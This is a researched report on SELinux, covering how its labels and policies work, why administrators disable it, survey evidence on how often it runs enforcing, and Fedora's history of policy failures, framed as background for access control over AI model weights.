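# Why administrators disable SELinux, and what that predicts for mandatory access control at AI developers

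## What SELinux does, and what switching it off means

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is a part of the Linux kernel that decides which programs may use which files, network ports and other programs. It applies a central set of rules, called the policy, which ordinary users cannot change. *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* (Loscocco and Smalley, 2001) describes how the United States National Security Agency (NSA) built it, after earlier prototypes with a contractor and a university research group. Red Hat Enterprise Linux ships with it switched on, and Android has included it since version 4.3. Many administrators still switch it off, which removes the protection it adds to the permissions that every Linux system already has.

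### Ordinary permissions and their gap

Linux gives every file an owner and a group, and stores permissions that set who may read, write or run it. A directory listing shows these permissions in a form like `-rw-rw-r--`, which means that the owner and members of the group may read and write the file, and everyone else may only read it. This system is called discretionary access control (DAC) because the owner can change the permissions at their discretion.

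DAC bases access on the user's identity, regardless of which program makes the request. Loscocco and Smalley point out in *Meeting Critical Security Objectives with Security-Enhanced Linux* that every program a user runs inherits all of that user's privileges. A game and a mail client started by the same person can read the same letters and private keys. If the game is malicious, it can alter those files, send them elsewhere, or loosen their permissions so that other accounts can read them.

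Many system services also run with far more privilege than they need, so a flaw in one can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Red Hat's *Introduction* to SELinux also gives the example of a user who carelessly makes a home directory readable by everyone, after which nothing else protects its contents.

Under mandatory access control (MAC), a system-wide policy set by an administrator determines access, rather than the owner. The policy can depend on the program as well as the user, and it can restrict even root, the administrator account. The Android Open Source Project's *SELinux concepts* gives the example of software that must run as root to write directly to a disk device. Under discretionary access control (DAC) alone, an attacker who takes over the root account can write to every such device, while an SELinux policy can restrict a root process to the devices it needs.

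### Labels, types and rules

SELinux attaches a label to every process and every file. The command `ls -Z` displays a file's label, for instance `unconfined_u:object_r:user_home_t:s0`. The four fields are an SELinux user, a role, a type and a security level. The type matters most, because the most common rules in the policy mention only types. The type of a running program is called its domain. The Apache web server runs in the domain `httpd_t`, the pages it serves normally have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`, and files that people create in their home directories have the type `user_home_t`.

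Inside the kernel a domain is just a type on a process, as Loscocco and Smalley explain, so one table can hold all the rules. Each entry pairs two types and lists what the first may do to the second. In the policy's own language, a simplified entry looks like this:

`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { read };`

The word `file` is the object's class. Classes let the policy treat a regular file differently from a disk device or a network socket, and the 2001 version already had 28 of them, with about 140 permissions. SELinux forbids any combination that has no entry in the table. Because of this default-deny principle, policy writers have to foresee everything a confined program legitimately does.

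When a program asks to open a file, the kernel checks the Unix permissions first. If they forbid access, the request fails, and SELinux neither evaluates its rules nor logs anything, according to Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*. If they permit it, SELinux looks for a rule that matches the program's domain, the file's type and class, and the requested operation. If there is one, the request goes through. Otherwise the program receives an error, and SELinux normally logs the denial. The kernel caches recent decisions, so it seldom has to search the policy itself. Because the Unix permissions are checked first, SELinux can only restrict access further and cannot open a file that they keep shut.

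When a program creates a file, the file by default takes the type of the directory it is created in, though the policy can specify another. The label is then stored with the file, and SELinux does not recompute it from the file's location. Red Hat's reason for using labels is that a file can have several valid path names, which would make path-based rules ambiguous. The design is sound, but moving a file can break a website because the file keeps its old label.

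### A web page in the wrong folder

Red Hat's *Maintaining SELinux Labels* works through the case of an administrator who writes a web page in her home directory and then moves it into `/var/www/html/`, the folder from which Apache serves pages. The page keeps its old label, with the type `user_home_t`, because moving a file does not create a new one. A page created in the folder would have taken the folder's type, `httpd_sys_content_t`.

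The page's Unix permissions are `-rw-rw-r--`, so everyone may read it, and Apache passes the first check. SELinux then looks for a rule that lets `httpd_t` read files of type `user_home_t`. The default policy has no such rule in force, so a visitor to the site gets a "permission denied" error. If the administrator had copied the page instead of moving it, the new file would have had the right type, and Apache would have served it.

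The repair is quick for someone who knows what has happened. The command `matchpathcon -V` compares a file's label with the one the policy prescribes for its location, and `restorecon` resets it. Other files can be mislabelled in the same way as web pages. The Fedora Project Wiki, run by the Linux distribution's community, describes an administrator who copies the name-resolution settings file `/etc/resolv.conf` to the temporary folder, edits it there and moves it back. The file then has the type for temporary files, so many confined programs can no longer read it.

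This is a false denial, meaning that SELinux has blocked something the administrator was entitled to do and needed done. Yet the policy is working as intended, because it keeps the web server away from home-directory files so that an intruder who takes over the server cannot read people's private documents. Red Hat advertises this as a benefit, since the label still protects files that users have exposed through careless use of `chmod`, the command that changes Unix permissions. But a page meant for publication and a private letter left open by mistake can have identical permissions and an identical type, so the label does not distinguish them.

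### Enforcing, permissive and disabled

SELinux has three states. The moved page fares differently in each.

| State | Apache asks for the moved page | What SELinux logs | New files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | SELinux blocks the read | A denial record for each attempt | Receive labels |
| Permissive | Apache reads the page | A denial record for the first attempt | Receive labels |
| Disabled | Apache reads the page | Nothing | Receive no labels |

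Unix permissions still apply whether SELinux is enforcing, permissive or disabled, so a machine with SELinux off is an ordinary DAC system. An attacker who takes over Apache on an enforcing machine can do only what the policy allows `httpd_t` to do. In Red Hat's example, that includes reading the site's pages but not accessing the temporary folder or the MariaDB database files on the same machine. In the permissive and disabled states, the attacker can do whatever Unix permissions allow Apache's account to do, including accessing every file that its owner has left open to all users.

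Red Hat lists other attacks that enforcement stops, including exploits of CVE-2019-9213, a 2019 kernel flaw, on processors that lack a particular hardware protection. These vendor examples show what the design can block, but not how often it has done so. Red Hat's *Using SELinux* says that SELinux cannot completely block attacks that trick a web server into reading files outside its folder, and claims only that it mitigates them.

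Permissive mode doesn't block policy violations, but it keeps most of the evidence of them. Administrators use it to rehearse enforcement, although its log differs from the one that enforcing mode would produce. It leaves out repeated violations, because the kernel reports only the first violation by a given domain on a given object. It also records accesses that a program would never attempt under enforcement. For example, a program that isn't allowed to read a directory stops there under enforcement and leaves one record, but in permissive mode it continues, and each file it reads inside adds another. The enforcing log is also incomplete, because policy authors can mark expected denials as not worth recording. The Fedora wiki warns that such rules sometimes hide the cause of a real failure.

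Disabling SELinux goes further than permissive mode, since the kernel loads no policy. It is also much harder to undo. The command `setenforce 0` puts a running machine into permissive mode at once, and `setenforce 1` puts it back; neither change survives a restart. But files created while SELinux is disabled get no labels, and enforcement depends on labels. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* explains how to re-enable SELinux: start in permissive mode, look for denials, have the system relabel its files at the next restart, and only then enforce. An administrator who skips the permissive stage risks a machine that will not start, because the programs that run first may need files that have no label yet.

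Disabling SELinux has become slightly more awkward. In version 8 of Red Hat's distribution, an administrator could still do it by changing one line in a configuration file, although Red Hat had deprecated that method and warned that it could crash the kernel. For version 10, Red Hat documents disabling it through a setting passed to the kernel at startup.

### Narrower switches

An administrator can make a single domain permissive instead of the whole machine. The command `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` does this for the web server's domain, so Apache serves the moved page and SELinux logs the violation while still enforcing policy on every other domain. According to Red Hat's *Permissive Domains*, people had earlier made entire systems permissive while they looked for the cause of one problem, because no such setting existed. Leaving the web server's domain permissive is still a considerable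 risk, because a web server open to the internet is among the programs that most need confining.

SELinux's maintainers do not intend permissive mode to be permanent. In 2022 Jeff Xu, a Chromium developer, proposed a kernel option to silence the records from permissive domains because they were flooding the log. Paul Moore rejected the patch on behalf of the kernel project, arguing that permissive mode is a development tool or an emergency fix, and that the proper solution is to adjust the policy or write a new module for it. *Add CONFIG_SECURITY_SELINUX_PERMISSIVE_DONTAUDIT* (Grift, 2023) reproduces the exchange. Xu's request suggests that some people had been running permissive domains long enough for the records to become a nuisance.

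Booleans are narrower still. Each is an on/off switch that the policy's writers included for a choice they expected administrators to face, and flipping it requires no knowledge of the underlying rules. One of them, `httpd_read_user_content`, applies to the example. In a bug report, de Jager (2016) recorded SELinux refusing Apache a page inside `/var/www/html/` that had the wrong label. The diagnostic tool on that machine suggested restoring the label (confidence score 92.2) or turning on the boolean (7.83). Either should make the page load. Restoring the label changes one file, whereas the boolean lets the web server read users' content generally, access that the default policy deliberately withholds.

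The last arrangement, running programs in an unconfined domain, leaves SELinux switched on. The Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Unconfined domains* describes such a domain as a regular SELinux domain to which the policy grants almost every possible privilege. SELinux still checks the program's requests but nearly always permits them, so it logs almost no denials. This makes an unconfined program less visible in the logs than a permissive one. Many programs run unconfined under the targeted policy, which confines only chosen services. Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users* states that all users, including administrators, are unconfined by default, although a program they start can still move into its own confined domain if the policy provides one.

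That default explains why SELinux lets the administrator move the page but later denies a different program access to it. Her own session is unconfined, and the other program is not. The default also means that a machine's SELinux mode is an incomplete guide to its protection. The command `getenforce` can return `Enforcing` on a server whose most important program, perhaps a custom application for which nobody has written a policy, runs in an unconfined domain.

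Model weights are the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. If they carried a mandatory label, a central policy, rather than the files' owner, would determine which programs could read them. A research engineer whose Unix permissions allowed her to read the weights would still need a rule for the program she was running. A use that the policy writers had not foreseen would fail, as Apache's request for the page did.

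## How many systems run without SELinux

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of Linux machines that run with SELinux off. The only large public count comes from Smolt, a now-retired program that let users of Fedora, the community distribution Red Hat sponsors, voluntarily send a description of their machine to a central database. Between 2008 and 2010, people on Fedora's mailing lists quoted Smolt's totals to argue both that most users kept SELinux and that a great many had got rid of it. Their figures for the share of machines with SELinux enabled ranged from 46.7% to 94%, mostly because they counted different machines.

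### 46.7% or 94%

Morris (2008) posted the totals on 19 February 2008, soon after they went online, in *SELinux smolt stats*, a thread on Fedora's mailing lists. The field "SELinux Enabled" was true for 162,262 (46.7%) of the 347,347 registered hosts and false for 185,085 (53.3%). Another list member asked whether this meant that more people disliked SELinux than liked it.

It did not, because "false" could mean either that SELinux was disabled or that Smolt did not know the setting. Walsh (2008), a Red Hat engineer writing in the same thread, explained that Smolt had collected no SELinux data from releases before Fedora 8 and recorded SELinux as disabled when it did not know a host's setting. Two days later Walsh added that the other half of the hosts had only failed to report SELinux as enabled, and had not reported it as disabled.

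Morris had meanwhile asked for a query covering Fedora 8 alone, which showed SELinux enabled on 94% of hosts. The older releases had distorted the total. Smolt listed 130,282 Fedora 8 hosts, so 94% leaves about 7,800 without SELinux. Morris also counted 6,437 hosts on development versions that he believed were reporting the setting. Even if all of those had SELinux off, only about 14,300 of the 185,085 "false" entries could have come from hosts that he thought were reporting it. The other 92% came mostly from machines on which Smolt had never checked the setting.

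### A correction that went wrong

Before he had the Fedora 8 query, Morris tried to correct the 46.7% by hand. He added up the hosts on releases he believed were reporting (Fedora 8 and the two development versions), got 136,719, and asked whether the enabled share was "thus at least 74%".

This does not follow. The calculation needs the number of enabled hosts among those 136,719, but the web page gave only the total for all releases, 162,262. Dividing that total by 136,719 gives an impossible 119%. Morris probably got 74% by dividing 136,719, the number of supposedly reporting hosts, by 185,085, the number of "false" entries, though he does not show his working. That ratio does not measure how many people had SELinux on.

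The mismatch also casts doubt on the data. At least 25,543 hosts with SELinux enabled must have been running something outside his three groups. If the 94% is right for Fedora 8, the number rises above 33,000. So either some older releases were reporting after all, or the database contained errors. Smalley (2008), one of SELinux's original developers at the NSA, recalled in the same thread that Fedora 7 and earlier had no reporting and that a test version of Fedora 8 had reported the setting incorrectly. He called the statistics page "essentially useless in its current form". Nemoy (2008), who worked on Smolt, answered that a database migration might have mixed up some of the fields, and that better reports would have to wait until after Fedora 9.

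The 94% figure is better than the 46.7% figure because it excludes hosts with no data. But Fedora 8 was only about three months old at the time, and Morris wrote that it was not clear what the numbers meant.

### Enabled is not enforcing

Hosts in permissive mode count as enabled too. When a list member asked whether "enabled" implied enforcing, Morris said it didn't, and added that he thought Smolt was just starting to collect the mode.

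In December, Anderson (2008) posted the most detailed surviving breakdown from the survey, in *SElinux on upgraded machines*. It covers about 175,385 hosts, half of February's total. Anderson does not explain the fall, but it may reflect Smalley's request in March to drop the releases before Fedora 8. SELinux was enabled on 85.5% of these hosts, which Smolt had sorted by mode as follows.

| Mode recorded by Smolt | Hosts | Share |
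|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | 132,704 | 75.7% |
| Disabled | 17,276 | 9.9% |
| "targeted" | 14,458 | 8.2% |
| Permissive | 5,484 | 3.1% |
| Not installed | 5,459 | 3.1% |

"Targeted" is the name of a policy, not a mode, so the mode of those 14,458 hosts is unknown. Smalley had complained in March about the same mixing of policies and modes. The enforcing share was between 75.7% and 83.9%, depending on how many of those hosts were enforcing.

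Another approach is to exclude the "targeted" hosts and those without SELinux installed. That leaves 155,464 hosts with a clear mode, of which 85.4% were enforcing, 11.1% disabled and 3.5% permissive. The 11.1% may still be too high, since Walsh's warning about unknown hosts could also apply to some of these entries. Among hosts that were clearly either enforcing or permissive, only about one in 25 was permissive.

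Nor do these numbers show how many programs on an enforcing host ran unconfined.

### The 2010 readings

Wade (2010), who worked on Red Hat's community projects, told a Fedora list in June that according to Smolt "33% of users turn the default SELinux off". Three weeks later Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, used the same statistics to put the share with SELinux enabled at 68.9%, and noted gaps in the data. Gaudreault (2010) replied in that thread that Smolt marked another 18.7% as "Unknown".

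Wade's 33% is close to the 31.1% left after subtracting Sundaram's 68.9% from 100%. He seems to have counted every host not recorded as enabled as one whose user had switched SELinux off. If the 31.1% includes the unknown hosts, only 12.4% of all hosts were known to have it off. It may not include them, because in December 2008 "Unknown" appeared only in Smolt's breakdown by policy, not in its breakdown into enabled and disabled, and a host with an unknown policy could still have SELinux enabled. The share recorded as off in July 2010 was therefore between 12.4% and 31.1%.

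Even the lower figure overstates how many people had turned SELinux off, because some had never had it on. By 2009 Smolt was also receiving reports from other distributions, and Morris (2009), in *What I HATE about F11*, noted that some of them had no real SELinux support. He expected the true share of systems with SELinux enabled to be much higher than the share on the website. Kreuter (2008) suggested in the earlier thread that some Fedora users had also gone without SELinux on an old release and had never found time to enable it after upgrading, since enabling it for the first time means scanning the whole file system. Such a host runs without SELinux because of a decision or default from years before.

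The early misreading seems to have persisted after it was corrected. In the July 2010 thread that Sundaram was answering, a developer wrote that nobody he knew enabled SELinux and that Smolt showed about half of users leaving it on. Smolt had shown about half in February 2008.

### Who sent in reports

All of these figures describe people who agreed to send a report. Nemoy estimated in 2008 that Smolt saw about 10% of Fedora's use. If this still held in December, and 75.7% of the hosts in the sample were enforcing, the share for all Fedora machines could in principle lie anywhere between 8% and 98%, because nothing is known about the other 90%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the size of the sample doesn't rule them out. The true share depends on whether people who declined to report differed from those who agreed, and Morris thought the difference could go either way. A privacy-minded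 user might refuse the survey and keep SELinux, while another might refuse it and remove SELinux along with every other default.

Timing is a more definite source of error. Lennart Poettering, another Linux developer, objected in the 2009 thread that Smolt collected its data during installation, before anyone had had time to disable SELinux. He also doubted the data in general, because the most popular sound card in Smolt's list was a model that had been out of production for about ten years. Morris answered that hosts reported again each month, so the SELinux figures jumped with each new release and then fell. If he is right, a count made soon after a release overstates how many people keep SELinux enabled. This affects Anderson's December figures, which date from about two weeks after Fedora 10 came out, and to a lesser degree the 94%.

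The sample also contains very few servers. Zaffar (2008), in *Fedora (again) forces me to disable SELinux*, gave the mix as 57% desktops, 20% laptops, 1% servers and 21% unknown. Even if all the unknown hosts were servers, servers made up only about 22% of the reports. This is a serious limit because the administrators in question mostly look after servers. A desktop user who never runs a web server or a database may never encounter a false denial, and so has little reason to change the setting. The Smolt data cannot show whether servers had SELinux off more or less often than desktops.

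Among Fedora users who volunteered a Smolt report around the end of 2008 and whose SELinux mode is clear, roughly one in nine had it disabled, and a few more had it in permissive mode. That is a large minority for a security feature that users have to go out of their way to turn off, but it is far from everyone.

### Asking administrators directly

A small survey from October 2009 reached people closer to the administrators this report is about. An administrator questioned colleagues at a hosting company that sold Linux services, then posted the survey to Fedora's SELinux mailing list. He asked whether they would choose disabled, permissive or enforcing mode when installing Fedora, and why. He also asked what they thought SELinux was for, and how they would rate ordinary Unix permissions out of five for desktops and for servers.

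He reported that colleagues who understood SELinux better were more likely to enable it. All of them saw it as fine-grained access control, but none could explain the advantages and drawbacks of discretionary and mandatory control. He concluded that administrators put most of their effort into preventing break-ins and give little thought to containing them, which is SELinux's main benefit.

The author called the survey unscientific. He said that the sample was far too small, that his questions might be the wrong ones, that his colleagues had more Linux experience than most people, and that already knowing them all biased his analysis. His message doesn't give the number of respondents or how many chose each setting. He also doesn't mention that the link between understanding SELinux and enabling it could run in either direction. People who keep it on have to learn how to deal with its denials,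 which people who switch it off on the first day never need to do. So the survey fits the idea that training would change what administrators do, but gives it little support.

### Since 2024

There seems to be no public count from 2024, 2025 or 2026 of how many hosts run SELinux in each mode, though several sources come close.

Red Hat probably has data on how many of its customers' machines run without SELinux, because its Insights service collects information from them. An accident in February 2024 nearly produced a count. *The SELinux problem that cast months-long shadow* (Horky, 2025) describes an update to the Insights client that made GPG, a program for checking signatures, write to a new temporary directory. The directory's label had the type `insights_client_tmp_t`, and the policy had no rule allowing GPG's domain to write there, so SELinux blocked the write and the client crashed.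 Because of an old configuration choice, the system did not restart the client, and the machine stopped reporting to Red Hat.

Horky says that this affected hosts with SELinux enabled on versions 8.6 and later of Red Hat's distribution and on version 9. Permissive mode would have allowed the write, so the machines that stopped reporting should have been the ones in enforcing mode, and counting them would have given a good estimate of enforcement among Insights customers. Red Hat's engineers tried to count the systems they had lost, but Horky's slides describe only the difficulty of getting that number and do not give it.

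Compliance scans, which check each machine against a list of security rules, are another possible source. Gregory's *2024 Cloud Threat Landscape Report* summarises how IBM's security researchers analysed the rules that Red Hat systems in the cloud failed most often. In organisations with all their systems in the cloud, the common failures involved matters such as firewall settings, mount options and home directories. In those with only some systems there, they involved authentication, cryptography and remote login. SELinux appears in neither list. That is weak evidence that it is usually on, because Gregory gives no failure rates, and a rule that a tenth of machines failed might still not make the list. The data also come from users of Red Hat's compliance service, who have chosen to measure their machines against a security standard and are surely more likely than most to leave SELinux running.

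A published pass rate may not show how many systems enforce SELinux, either. Datadog's *Ensure SELinux is Not Disabled*, a rule in a commercial monitoring product, accepts both enforcing and permissive modes, so a fleet could pass with every host in permissive mode. Permissive mode also doesn't always mean that somebody relaxed the setting, because AWS's *SELinux* notes that Amazon Linux 2023 used it by default.

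Other counts cover software rather than SELinux settings. The closest current equivalent to Smolt is the Popularity Contest run by Debian, another Linux distribution, to which volunteers send weekly lists of their installed packages. One recent edition drew on 297,497 submissions, but a list of packages does not show what mode SELinux is in. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) examined source packages in four operating systems, including 66,166 in Fedora 37, and found that relatively few call the systems' sandboxing functions directly. This reflects what developers build into their programs, and administrators can leave SELinux on or off regardless.

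Command Linux's *SELinux And AppArmor Adoption Statistics 2026* reports that 55.6% of enterprise Linux environments enforced SELinux or AppArmor in 2025. It credits "aggregated industry data" without describing a sample or a method. Because the figure combines SELinux with AppArmor, a different mandatory access control system that Ubuntu uses, it could not give a rate for SELinux even if it were reliable. As confirmation, the page cites a market study in which more than 55% of organisations had deployed one of these systems or something similar in the previous year. That study counts organisations that have deployed such a system somewhere, while the 55.6% figure counts environments that enforce one, so the agreement between the two figures is no reason to trust either.

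### Where "everyone disables it" comes from

The belief that most people disable SELinux rests mostly on what administrators know of their colleagues. The blog post *Seriously, stop disabling SELinux* bases the claim on "many discussions with fellow Linux users". indolering (2020), in *LSM stacking and the future*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, quotes a reader who said that all the Fedora and Red Hat users they knew had it off, and who could find no recent reliable statistics. On a mailing list for CentOS, which was a free rebuild of Red Hat's distribution, one administrator mentioned disabling it on the last 1,000 hosts they had installed. When someone asked the same list for production statistics in 2012, Peltier (2012), in *selinux on/off percentage*, described only his own machines.

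Other informal evidence suggests the opposite. *Stackoverflow.com and the SELinux poll* describes what happened when its author asked "Do you disable SELinux?" on the programmers' question site, which had just opened to the public. Many respondents had kept SELinux enabled, and some wrote their own policies. The author gives no tally, and people who answer a question about SELinux are probably more interested in it than most.

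There is no reason to think these people misdescribed their colleagues. But administrators in one company tend to copy one another's setup, so a thousand hosts may reflect a single decision. People are also more likely to post about denials than about machines on which SELinux has never caused trouble. Morris made a related point in 2009 when he warned Poettering that what a highly technical developer sees around him may be very different from what happens elsewhere.

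If disabling is more common among developers than among ordinary users, it does more harm than its share of machines suggests, because developers who disable SELinux miss faults that users then encounter. The developer who wrote in July 2010 that nobody he knew enabled SELinux guessed that experienced users and developers often turned it off because of past trouble, and called the situation "a bit of a catch 22". Sundaram replied that package maintainers who don't test with SELinux enforcing are not doing a good job, since enforcing is the default and users will run into the faults. The Insights failure of 2024 shows that such faults can get past testing at Red Hat too. According to Horky, neither the manual nor the automated tests checked for SELinux denials, so the fault did its damage on customers' machines.

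## Why the policy is so large, and the retreat from confining everything

One missing policy rule caused the Insights failure of 2024. Any change in a program may require a change in the policy, which a small group at Red Hat and Fedora maintains for the whole distribution.

### What one program needs

*Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) goes through the policy file for `ntpd`, a daemon (background program) that keeps a computer's clock accurate. The file defines one type for the record of the clock's drift and another for the network port that `ntpd` uses. It lists every type of file and directory the daemon touches, with the access allowed to each. It also grants read access to the kernel's random-number device, permission to create sockets and bind the port, and the capability to change the daemon's scheduling priority. Edge called this detail "eye opening" for a seemingly simple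 daemon. He wrote that the detail, multiplied by the number of daemons on a typical system, explained why some critics thought SELinux too complicated to be useful.

Few of these needs are obvious from a program's purpose. Red Hat's *RHBA 2024:9337* (2024), the notice for a policy update to version 9 of its distribution, lists dozens of small faults that customers and testers found. SELinux had stopped the mail server sendmail from checking whether the machine had IPv6 networking disabled. It had also stopped the program that saves crash dumps from reading a file about the crashed process, and a time-keeping service from writing to a directory of kernel settings. A test on IBM's mainframe processors revealed another denial, in a network service. A program's accesses depend on its libraries, the kernel, the hardware and the options an administrator has chosen, and each combination may need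 permissions that the others don't.

A program's developers decide what it needs to access when they write its code, and the policy writers then have to work that out from outside. Their list goes out of date whenever the code changes. A participant in Zaffar's 2008 thread blamed SELinux's many policy bugs on this, because the policy was being written for a Fedora that kept changing. He also said that Walsh fixed at least 80% of the bugs he reported by the next day, which is impressive, but someone had to run into each bug before it could be fixed.

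Maintainers are still adding permissions to the policy. The 4 October 2025 entry in Fedora's *selinux-policy-targeted-42.12-1.fc43* (2025) lists seven changes, five of which give a named program one more permission. One lets a location service read the attributes of the shared-memory file system. AlmaLinux is a free rebuild of Red Hat's distribution, and its copy of Red Hat's policy package, *SELinux policy configuration*, has similar entries from August 2026, including one that allows the Insights client to read desktop settings files in home directories.

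### Counting the rules

The command `seinfo` prints the size of a machine's policy. Red Hat's *Information Gathering Tools* reproduces its output:

| Item | Count |
|---|---|
| Types | 3,001 |
| Rules that allow an access | 262,796 |
| Rules that keep an expected denial out of the log | 156,710 |
| Rules that set the type of a new process or file | 10,760 |
| Booleans | 158 |

The policy therefore contained three rules for hiding denials for every five that permitted something. An older guide, for version 6 of Red Hat's distribution, prints the same numbers for an earlier policy format, so the company seems to have reused old output. Neither Red Hat nor Fedora appears to have published a count for a current release. Since the changelogs consist largely of additions, today's policy is probably larger, but the table does not show by how much.

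Booleans have multiplied too. CentOS's *Files and Directories of the Targeted Policy*, from the guide to version 4, lists only 20. Thirteen of them each exempted one daemon from confinement, and the file came with the DHCP server already exempted. The other seven controlled things like whether Apache could run scripts or read home directories. With 158 booleans, an administrator is much more likely to find a ready-made switch for her problem, if she knows to look for one.

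The number of rules is a poor guide to what a policy permits, because one rule can name a whole group of types. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) instead breaks every rule into "boxes", each a single combination of domain, type, class and permission, such as `httpd_t` reading a file of type `httpd_sys_content_t`. It covers 16,100 commits (recorded changes) to Android's policy between January 2012 and August 2018.

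The numbers of rules and boxes both grew roughly exponentially, except between mid-2013 and mid-2015. In that period, a Google engineer made a change that cut the number of rules from 1,000 to 200 while the number of boxes rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000. After the change, the policy restricted almost nothing. The commit message began "Make all domains unconfined" and said that Google would tighten the rules over time.

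Im and colleagues also found that the count can rise when the policy gets tighter. After researchers disclosed Stagefright, a flaw in Android's media software, Google split the media server into several services with fewer privileges each. The number of media-related boxes rose sharply, though all the new services lost the old server's permission to write ordinary files. A rising count can mean a looser policy or a more finely divided one, so it does not measure security.

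The box count does indicate how hard a policy is to understand. In Android 9, five rules together accounted for more than 110,000 boxes. In another case, 23 rules, most of them about hardware services, each let the central system process search system directories. Withdrawing that permission would have meant finding and changing all 23. The paper's claim that the box count grows faster than exponentially is less well supported, because it rests on curves fitted to three successive stretches of data, with large jumps at major releases.

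### Fedora Core 2

Fedora first tried SELinux in the second test release of Fedora Core 2, in early 2004. The release enforced the NSA's strict policy, which covered every program. Walsh (2004), in *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, recalled that this exposed hundreds of problems in the policy. SELinux also conflicted with the rest of the operating system for users who had customised their systems in ways its policy writers had not expected.

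Many of the people who might have repaired the policy stopped using it. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, wrote that a high percentage of Fedora's developers seemed to have disabled SELinux during that test, and that many other testers probably had too. He based this on conversations in Red Hat's office and gave no figure.

On 20 April, Nottingham (2004) announced for the Fedora team in *Fedora Core 2 and SELinux* that the third test release and the final version would include SELinux but leave it disabled. Anyone who wanted it would have to pass `selinux` to the installer. He cited testing and feedback from inside and outside the company, and said that enabling it by default could damage the aims of both SELinux and Fedora.

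Ten days later, Smalley (2004), in *Core 2 SELinux installation*, argued for shipping a second, relaxed policy alongside the strict one. The relaxed policy could merge many domains and types, which would make it much easier to get right, and users would be less inclined to disable SELinux altogether. A separate policy would also protect the strict one, whose default settings Fedora had been loosening to make it bearable for everybody. Smalley wrote that forcing a single policy on all users seemed to be leading to SELinux being disabled by default. He feared that systems with and without it would then become two incompatible products.

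Fedora had adopted this plan by September. Under the new targeted policy, SELinux confined nine daemons, among them Apache, `ntpd` and the name server `named`. Almost everything else, including users' login sessions, ran in the domain `unconfined_t`. According to Walsh, an administrator who couldn't get her web server to run as she wanted could turn off confinement for that daemon alone. The targeted policy was on by default in Core 3. Users could still choose the strict policy, but Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* advised against it for anyone not confident about solving policy problems.

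Fedora's FAQ for Core 3, which Edge quotes, gives two reasons for the change. The first is the hundreds of faults, which developers could in principle have fixed one by one. The second is that no single strict policy would suit the many environments of Fedora's users, and that running one on anything except a default installation would take "local expertise". A central team cannot fix this second problem, because it doesn't know what each administrator has changed.

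Some people who had given up on the old policy did not start using the new one. Walters warned that anyone who had disabled SELinux during the Core 2 tests would keep that setting when they upgraded, and asked them to undo it. Soon afterwards a tester turned SELinux off again, and Spaleta (2004), in *some questions regarding FC3t2 release notes*, asked him why, because the new policy needed testing.

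### What the retreat gave up

The strict policy was meant to cover the programs that expose ordinary users most. In the post that Smalley was answering, Bill Rugolsky argued that browsers, mail clients and media players most needed confinement, because users would inevitably open a malicious link or attachment. He thought it would hardly matter if the attacker did not become root, since the user's own files were already within reach. Confining the mail server but not the browser, he wrote, was like double-locking the front door and leaving the bathroom window open. Fedora's targeted policy left the browser unconfined.

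In practice the loss was smaller than this suggests. Smalley pointed out that Fedora's default settings already let the browser read and write in home directories, which undid much of the benefit of confining it. Core 2 had also shipped with SELinux off, so for most users the alternative to nine confined daemons was no confined daemons. People did leave the targeted policy on. Most of the Smolt hosts with a clear mode in December 2008 were enforcing. Smolt's volunteers were not the developers Walters had talked to, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how much of the difference came from the policy.

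The policy leaves a gap for any program it does not name. *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems*, by Chen, Li and Mao, describes a tool that uses a machine's policy, Unix permissions and running services to work out which programs an attacker would have to compromise to reach a given goal. One goal was to leave a malicious program somewhere on the disk and wait for a user to run it. On Ubuntu 8.04 with SELinux, compromising any one of the network-facing programs was enough. The planted program would run unconfined because it was not on the list of programs to confine and nothing marked it as having come from outside.

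Google eventually reversed its retreat. Im and colleagues traced about a year and a half of work in which Android's developers added specific rules, tested them, and removed the parts of the unconfined domain that the new rules had made unnecessary. By Android 6.0, nothing used the domain. Google controlled the base system it was confining, whereas Fedora's developers had no such control over the environments where the strict policy had failed.

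### An update that blocked its own repair

Under the targeted policy, every machine still depends on a central file. In January 2014 Fedora distributed a faulty version, 3.12.1-116, to users of Fedora 20. On 16 January, *rpm scriptlets are exiting with status 127* (Mossor, 2014), which became bug 1054350, reported that packages were failing to install properly. The failures were in their scriptlets, the short scripts that run when a user installs or removes a package. *Latest selinux-policy and selinux-policy-targeted update breaks RPM scriptlets execution* (Rubin, 2014) confirmed the next day, on two machines, that the new policy caused the failures and the previous version did not.

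Another Fedora user replied to Mossor within ten minutes that `setenforce 0` made the problem go away and that a corrected policy, 3.12.1-117, already existed. Its changelog included "Add back rpm_run for unconfined_t". An omission in the central policy had broken software installation through RPM, Fedora's package system, even for unconfined users, whom the policy was not supposed to restrict.

The corrected policy was itself a package, so the fault stopped it from installing. Mossor had to switch to permissive mode to install it, and could then return to enforcing. The maintainer, Miroslav Grepl, confirmed that users would have to do this by hand, and apologised. Some were left with half-finished updates, including new kernels that the system listed as installed but did not offer at startup. The bug record eventually gathered 39 duplicate reports. One user complained that he would never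 have heard of the remedy if he had not filed a report. Sundaram sent out a general announcement, *RPM scriptlets failing during updates* (2014), on 19 January, three days after Mossor's report.

So the official fix for a SELinux fault began with turning off enforcement, and users who had already disabled SELinux would not have noticed the fault.

Kofler (2014), in *Drawing lessons from fatal SELinux bug #1054350*, concluded that Fedora should ship without SELinux. He objected that a single policy is meant to specify everything any program in Fedora will ever need to do. He argued that this approach creates a single point of failure, cannot scale, and duplicates the logic in the programs' code. He added that users were leaving for Ubuntu over the bug, though he cited only one who had said so.

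The replies mostly defended SELinux and blamed the testing. Sandeen (2014), writing from a Red Hat address, thought that anyone who believed the policy duplicated application code did not understand how SELinux works. He added that if Fedora dropped every package that had a serious bug, it would have no file systems left. drago01 (2014) compared SELinux to other protections that only prevent things, such as the one that stops programs from running code in data memory. Beveridge (2014) said SELinux was the main reason his company had chosen Fedora and Red Hat over other distributions.

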